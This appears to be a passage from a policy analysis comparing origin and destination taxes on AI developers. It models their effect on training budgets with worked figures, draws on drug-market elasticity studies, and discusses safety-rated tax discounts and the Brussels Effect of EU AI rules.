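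A 10% destination tax applies to the 30% of sales made in H, so a developer that bears the tax keeps 97 cents of each dollar it earns worldwide. A 10% origin tax leaves sales alone but makes a dollar of training cost $1.10. In both cases, the developer's new budget follows from the same formula:

*new training ÷ old training* = (*sales kept per dollar ÷ cost of a dollar of training*)<sup>1/0.7</sup>

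The destination tax multiplies training spending by 0.97<sup>1/0.7</sup>, or about 0.957, reducing it from $3 billion to $2.87 billion. The origin tax multiplies it by (1 ÷ 1.1)<sup>1/0.7</sup>, or about 0.873, reducing it to $2.62 billion. Under full border adjustment, the developer pays the 10% tax on only the 30% of its training that H assigns to its own customers, so a dollar of training costs $1.03.

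| 10% tax | Cut in training if the developer stays in H | Cut if it trains in F |
|---|---|---|
| **Origin tax** | 12.7% | None |
| **Destination tax** | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| **Full border adjustment** | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| **Combined tax, no rebate** | 12.7% | 4.1% |

Before the developer reacts, the origin and destination taxes would each cost it $300 million. But the origin tax cuts training three times as much, because it adds 10 cents to the cost of each extra dollar of training, while the destination tax takes only 3 cents from the sales that dollar brings in. To cut training by 12.7% with a destination tax, H would need a rate of about 30%, which its residents might find hard to accept.

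The origin tax achieves nothing if the developer leaves. If the chance that it stays is *p*, the expected cut in training is *p* × 12.7%, which is more than the destination tax's 4.3% when *p* is above about one third. H could therefore expect a larger cut from the origin tax even if it thought the developer was somewhat more likely to leave than to stay. The combined tax cuts training by 4.1% even if the developer leaves, so its expected cut is larger than the destination tax's if there is more than about a 1.5% chance that the developer stays.

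This comparison leaves out developers that were always in F. Suppose ten developers train in H and five in F, each with the same budget and the same share of sales in H. A destination tax cuts training at all fifteen, by $1.9 billion in total. An origin tax cuts it by $3.8 billion if all ten in H stay, and has no effect on the five in F. About half of H's training, rather than a third, must now stay for the origin tax to cut training as much as the destination tax does.

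### What changes if customers bear the tax

The 4.3% figure assumes that the developer absorbs the destination tax. If it instead adds the tax to its prices in H and its customers buy as much as before, its income and training don't change. If they buy 5% less, the developer loses 1.5% of its total sales and cuts training by about 2.1%. If they buy 10% less, the cut is 4.3% again. A tax that customers pay without using less AI therefore doesn't reduce the danger from use or from training.

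Customers can end up paying most of a sales tax. Cui cites studies that found Airbnb guests paid most of the cost when the company began collecting hotel and sales taxes.

If the developer absorbs the tax, running costs make the tax reduce training more. If serving customers costs 30 cents per dollar of sales, the developer has 70 cents left, and the tax takes 3 of them. The cut in training rises to about 6.1%, and the origin tax then needs a 48% chance of keeping the developer in H.

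The formula also assumes that developers stop training when another dollar no longer pays for itself. A company that expects the winner of the AI race to earn trillions might instead spend all the money it can raise. If it had only $3 billion, the origin tax would cut its training to $2.73 billion, a drop of about 9%. The destination tax would cut it to $2.7 billion, a drop of 10%, wherever the company trained. This case fits a developer short of cash better than one with reserves as large as Anthropic's.

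Less training may also be a smaller loss to society than to the developer. Cui notes that digital platforms often spend money to win market share, which is worth more to the company than to everyone else, and suggests that a tax on revenue could usefully discourage such spending. The same may apply to two developers that train similar models to win the same customers.

Irwin and colleagues rate the risk to innovation as low for a token tax and high for a tax on computing. They want to raise money without slowing AI down, so they count this in favour of the token tax. For a government worried about training, the same rating is a reason to prefer the tax on computing.

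### What drug companies do when their markets change

With an exponent of 0.3, a 1% fall in expected sales cuts training by about 1.4%. Economists call this ratio an elasticity. There is no good estimate of this elasticity for AI, but there are many for medicines, which also cost a lot to develop and comparatively little to copy.

The effect of market size on research is hard to estimate, mainly because good drugs also create large markets. Acemoglu and Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation*, dealt with this by using changes in the age and income of the American population. As the baby boomers grew older, the market for drugs that middle-aged people take expanded and the market for young people's drugs shrank, for reasons unrelated to any laboratory's success. They found that a 1% larger potential market led to about 4% more new drugs, not counting generics. Actual sales also rose by about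 4%, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to sales.

Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found a much weaker response. Their preferred estimate is that a 10% larger expected market leads to 2.3% more new drugs, or one new drug for every $2.5 billion of extra revenue. Part of the gap arises because they used worldwide sales, while drug companies make most of their profit in the United States. Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues (2025), in *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation*, convert the same result to an elasticity of between 0.23 and 0.58 for American sales. After reviewing this and other research, they put the long-run elasticity between 0.25 and 1.5.

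The 1.4 in the AI example is near the top of that range. But the medical studies mostly count new drugs or clinical trials, while the example measures spending. A company that expects less revenue will probably drop its least promising projects first, so its spending could fall by a larger percentage than its number of successful drugs.

*The Heterogeneous Impact of Market Size on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2024) also found a link in other industries. French companies patented more after demand rose in their export markets, but only two to five years later, and the response came from companies that were already more productive. If frontier developers respond with a similar delay, that is another reason not to judge H's tax after one year.

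Some evidence points the other way. In 2022 the Inflation Reduction Act allowed Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, to negotiate the prices of some drugs. Critics warned that this would reduce research. *Research and development intensity and the Inflation Reduction Act's prescription drug provisions* (Frank and Graham, 2025) found that companies that had earned more of their revenue from Medicare increased their research by more after the law passed than companies that had earned less, although the difference was statistically significant on only one of the two kinds of measure. The law also capped what patients pay, which probably raised demand, and the lower prices apply only years after a drug's approval. The law may therefore not have reduced expected revenue much, so the result doesn't show that companies ignore it.

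Basic science seems to respond less to market size than product development does. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, in *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, found no effect on biomedical research in the ten years after Medicare enlarged the market by covering prescription drugs. A destination tax might likewise reduce the training of commercial models without affecting the research that makes the next generation possible.

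The response can also shrink over time. Filson and colleagues describe a simulation in which every country abandoned its drug price controls. The number of research programmes almost tripled at first, then settled at about 50% above its old level because companies realised that so many new drugs would compete with one another. A tax could have the reverse effect. Some developers would train less, and their rivals, facing weaker competition, would train more and offset part of the cut.

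Fortunately, the choice between the two taxes hardly depends on the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Cut from a 10% destination tax | Cut from a 10% origin tax if the developer stays | Chance of staying at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.25** | 0.8% | 2.4% | 32% |
| **1** | 3.0% | 9.1% | 33% |
| **1.43** | 4.3% | 12.7% | 33% |

A low elasticity shrinks both cuts in about the same proportion, so the chance at which they are equal stays close to 30%, H's share of sales. At the low end of the elasticity range, neither tax does much to limit training at this tax rate, and a government would have to justify either one mainly by its effect on use or by what the revenue pays for.

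### A lower rate for safer models

H could extend its discount for developers that screen their customers to cover models that meet a safety standard, taxing sales of those models at 2% and sales of ordinary models at 10%. The developer in the running example would save 8% of its $3 billion of sales in H, or $240 million a year, by meeting the standard.

It would have four choices. It could make its model safer for everyone, build a safer version for H alone, pay the full rate, or stop selling in H. The best choice depends on these amounts:

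- *B* is the tax it would save by meeting the standard.
- *C* is the cost of making the model safer.
- *D* is the cost of keeping a separate version for H.
- *L* is the profit it would lose in F if customers there found the safer version less useful.

| Choice | When it is the cheapest |
|---|---|
| **Change the model everywhere** | *L* is less than *D*, and *C* + *L* is less than *B* |
| **Make a version for H** | *D* is less than *L*, and *C* + *D* is less than *B* |
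| **Pay the full rate** | *B* is less than *C* plus the smaller of *D* and *L* |
| **Stop selling in H** | The profit from H before tax is less than the cost of the cheapest other choice |

The figures below include $60 million of tax at the low rate for the two choices that meet the standard. A separate version costs $50 million.

| | Change everywhere | Version for H | Pay the full rate |
|---|---|---|---|
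| **Safety costs $80 million, $20 million of profit lost in F** | **$160 million** | $190 million | $300 million |
| **Safety costs $80 million, $200 million lost in F** | $340 million | **$190 million** | $300 million |
| **Safety costs $250 million, $200 million lost in F** | $510 million | $360 million | **$300 million** |

None of these developers would leave H. If running costs are 30% of sales, the developer makes $2.1 billion a year there before tax, far more than any of the bills in the table. A tax on sales shrinks with the market, so the rate alone would rarely drive a developer out of even a small country. In a country with $100 million of sales, the developer would make $70 million before tax and owe at most $10 million. It might leave if selling there also required something with a large fixed cost, such as an audit that exposed its trade secrets.

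A separate version for H solves only part of H's problem, because the less safe original still exists in the developer's laboratory and people in F can still use it to attack hospitals in H. To prevent this, H could set the rate according to the least safe model that the developer sells anywhere. The developer in the second row would then have to change its model everywhere, for $340 million, or pay $300 million. It would pay, and H's residents would lose the safer version. This rule makes sense only if enough developers resemble the one in the first row, or if H widens the gap between the rates.

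H could also assess the laboratory and offer the lower rate to developers that keep their test systems properly sealed, protect their unreleased models from theft and let independent inspectors check both. This would give a destination tax some influence over the danger from training in F, which a flat rate affects only through the size of the budget. H's inspectors have no right to enter a building in F, but a developer might invite them in to save $240 million. The government of F might object to foreign officials inspecting its most valuable companies.

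At the discounted rate of 2%, the destination tax cuts training by only 0.9%, instead of 4.3%. H would give up most of the reduction in training in exchange for safer methods, which is a good trade only if the standard lowers the danger.

### When one market's rules spread

Companies have long had to decide whether to follow one market's rules everywhere. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) describes how the European Union influences companies and governments around the world without a treaty. If a company has to change its product for European customers, it may be cheaper to sell the changed product to everyone.

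In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) gives five conditions for one market's rules to change products sold in others. The market must be large. Its government must have the capacity to write and enforce rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. It must also be impractical or too expensive for the company to treat each market separately, which Bradford calls non-divisibility.

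The two taxes differ on the condition about movement. Consumers in H rarely emigrate to escape a tax on chatbots, but training is more like capital, which can move to where the rules are lighter. An origin tax therefore has little power to set a global standard.

A flat destination tax doesn't spread either, because prices are divisible: a developer can easily charge H's customers 10% more and everyone else the old price. The tax changes the product in other markets only through its effect on the developer's training budget. A discount for safety can change the product more directly because it depends on the properties of the model itself.

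Bradford gives legal, technical, economic and reputational reasons why a company might not divide its markets. One legal reason is that a merger between global companies cannot take place in one country and not in another. A tax rate based on a developer's conduct everywhere would have a similar effect, since a separate version for one market could not qualify for it. A company may also worry about its reputation if customers in one country learn that it protects people elsewhere better.

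Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied this reasoning to the EU's AI Act while it was still a proposal. In their account, a company first decides whether the European market is still worth serving. If it stays, it offers the European version everywhere when that is more profitable than running two versions. They expected parts of the Act to have a worldwide effect, particularly where large American technology companies sold products that the Act classed as high-risk.

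Siegmann and Anderljung's most useful idea for a safety discount is "early forking", which means making a fundamental change early in development and maintaining two systems from then on. Early changes are expensive to duplicate, so the company is more likely to make them for everyone. They expected little worldwide effect from a rule that only required a chatbot to announce that it was a machine, because the company could cheaply add the notice late in development and show it to Europeans alone.

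The same distinction applies to safety measures. A developer can block dangerous requests with a filter that it switches on only for customers in H, so *D* is close to zero and other countries gain nothing. Removing information about dangerous viruses from the training text is an early change, so the developer would have to pretrain a second model to sell the old version as well. Siegmann and Anderljung report that training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, is believed to have cost $4.6 million. If the final run for the running example's model takes a tenth of the $3 billion budget, a second run would cost $300 million, which is more than the $240 million that the lower rate saves. The developer would therefore either remove the information for everyone or pay the full rate.

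H therefore has some control over whether its standard spreads. If it wants to influence models sold in F, it should give the discount mainly for changes made early in training. If it gives the same discount for a filter, most developers will choose the filter.

Demand abroad can still stop a standard from spreading. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that European buyers could replace a regulated AI product only with another compliant product or a human worker, while buyers elsewhere could choose a competitor's product that doesn't follow European rules. A model that refuses more requests might lose customers in F to one that refuses fewer. In the first row of the cost table, the safer model becomes the worldwide standard only because F's customers barely mind it.

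Earlier European laws have changed products elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung report that 58% of popular websites gave American users two rights from the EU's data protection law, to have their data deleted and to take it elsewhere. They also report that EU rules strongly influenced the chemicals industry, where companies sell worldwide, but did not spread in metals, where most companies sell in one region. The AI industry resembles chemicals, except in China, where technology companies mostly sell at home and those that sell abroad already tend to have separate products.

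### How developers have responded to EU rules

Siegmann and Anderljung also expected that some companies would build first for other markets and enter Europe later. Developers have since delayed products, withheld them and accepted European rules, sometimes all in the same year.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. A month earlier, the EU published a voluntary code of practice to help developers meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The safety chapter asks developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Because these companies offer broadly the same models around the world, any extra testing they do for European regulators should help customers elsewhere too. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had their own safety policies, so it is hard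 to know how much the code changed their practices.

In other cases, companies withheld products from Europeans. Apple kept its AI features off iPhones in the EU in 2024, blaming the EU's competition rules for large platforms, and released them there in spring 2025. OpenAI left the European Economic Area out of the initial launch of its ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Meta's licence for Llama 4, a family of open-weight models released in April 2025, grants no rights to people who live in the EU or companies based there, though they can use products that others build with the models.

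Delaying a feature is an easy way to treat one market separately, because the company only has to switch the feature off by country until its lawyers are satisfied. Meta's exclusion fits the condition for leaving a market. A company that gives a model away earns nothing directly from European downloads, so even a small legal risk can outweigh the benefit of allowing them. A destination tax set as a percentage of the price would be zero on a free model, so it would give Meta no reason to exclude a market. A fixed fee per token might, if H tried to collect it from the developer.

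These cases are better evidence about laws than about taxes. A company that fails to meet a legal requirement can be fined or banned, so it must comply or leave. Under a risk-rated tax, it can also pay and stay, which in the running example means paying $300 million to keep a market worth $2.1 billion. H should therefore expect companies to withhold fewer products and make fewer changes to their models under the tax than under a rule. H would need the rule for any danger it considers unacceptable at any price.

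The European examples also involve different motives. Apple objected to competition law, while Meta complained about unpredictable regulation in general. Neither case shows how a developer would react if a government offered it a lower tax bill for running a safer laboratory.

### Which markets are large enough

The EU's influence over models depends on its share of sales, which Siegmann and Anderljung estimated in several ways. One forecaster put European spending on AI at about $17 billion in 2021, or 20% of the world total. The European Commission assumed that the EU's share of AI would match its share of software, about 22%. Siegmann and Anderljung settled on the EU's share of the world economy, 15%, as a minimum for its share of AI. They also cite an estimate that the United States and the EU together account for more than half of AI spending.

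In more recent figures, no single country appears to dominate use. According to Anthropic, the United States accounted for about 22% of the use of its Claude chatbot in August 2025, and India, in second place, for about 7%. The American share of Anthropic's revenue is likely to be larger than its share of use, because businesses and people in rich countries probably pay more for each conversation.

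The table shows the 10% destination tax, reduced to 2% for safer models, in markets of different sizes. In each case, the developer has $10 billion of worldwide sales.

| Taxing market's share of sales | Cut in training | Tax saved by a safer model |
|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 0.7% | $40 million |
| **15%, the low estimate for the EU** | 2.1% | $120 million |
| **22%, the high estimate for the EU** | 3.1% | $176 million |
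| **50%, roughly the EU and the United States** | 7.1% | $400 million |

A country with 5% of sales has almost no effect on training, and its discount would not cover any of the safety improvements in the earlier cost table. With 15% of sales, the developer that loses $20 million in F would make its model safer everywhere to get the discount. The developer that loses $200 million in F would pay the full rate, because the $120 million discount is slightly less than the $130 million cost of a safer version for the taxing market alone. At 22%, that developer would build the separate version. In the most expensive case, safety and a separate version cost $300 million, which the discount would cover only at 50%.

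Small countries could get more influence by adopting the same safety standard, even if they set different tax rates. A developer that met the standard once would then save tax in all of them. With three countries at 5% each, it would save $120 million, the same as the low estimate for the EU. If their standards differed, the developer would have to meet each one separately to save $40 million, and it would probably pay the tax in all three instead.
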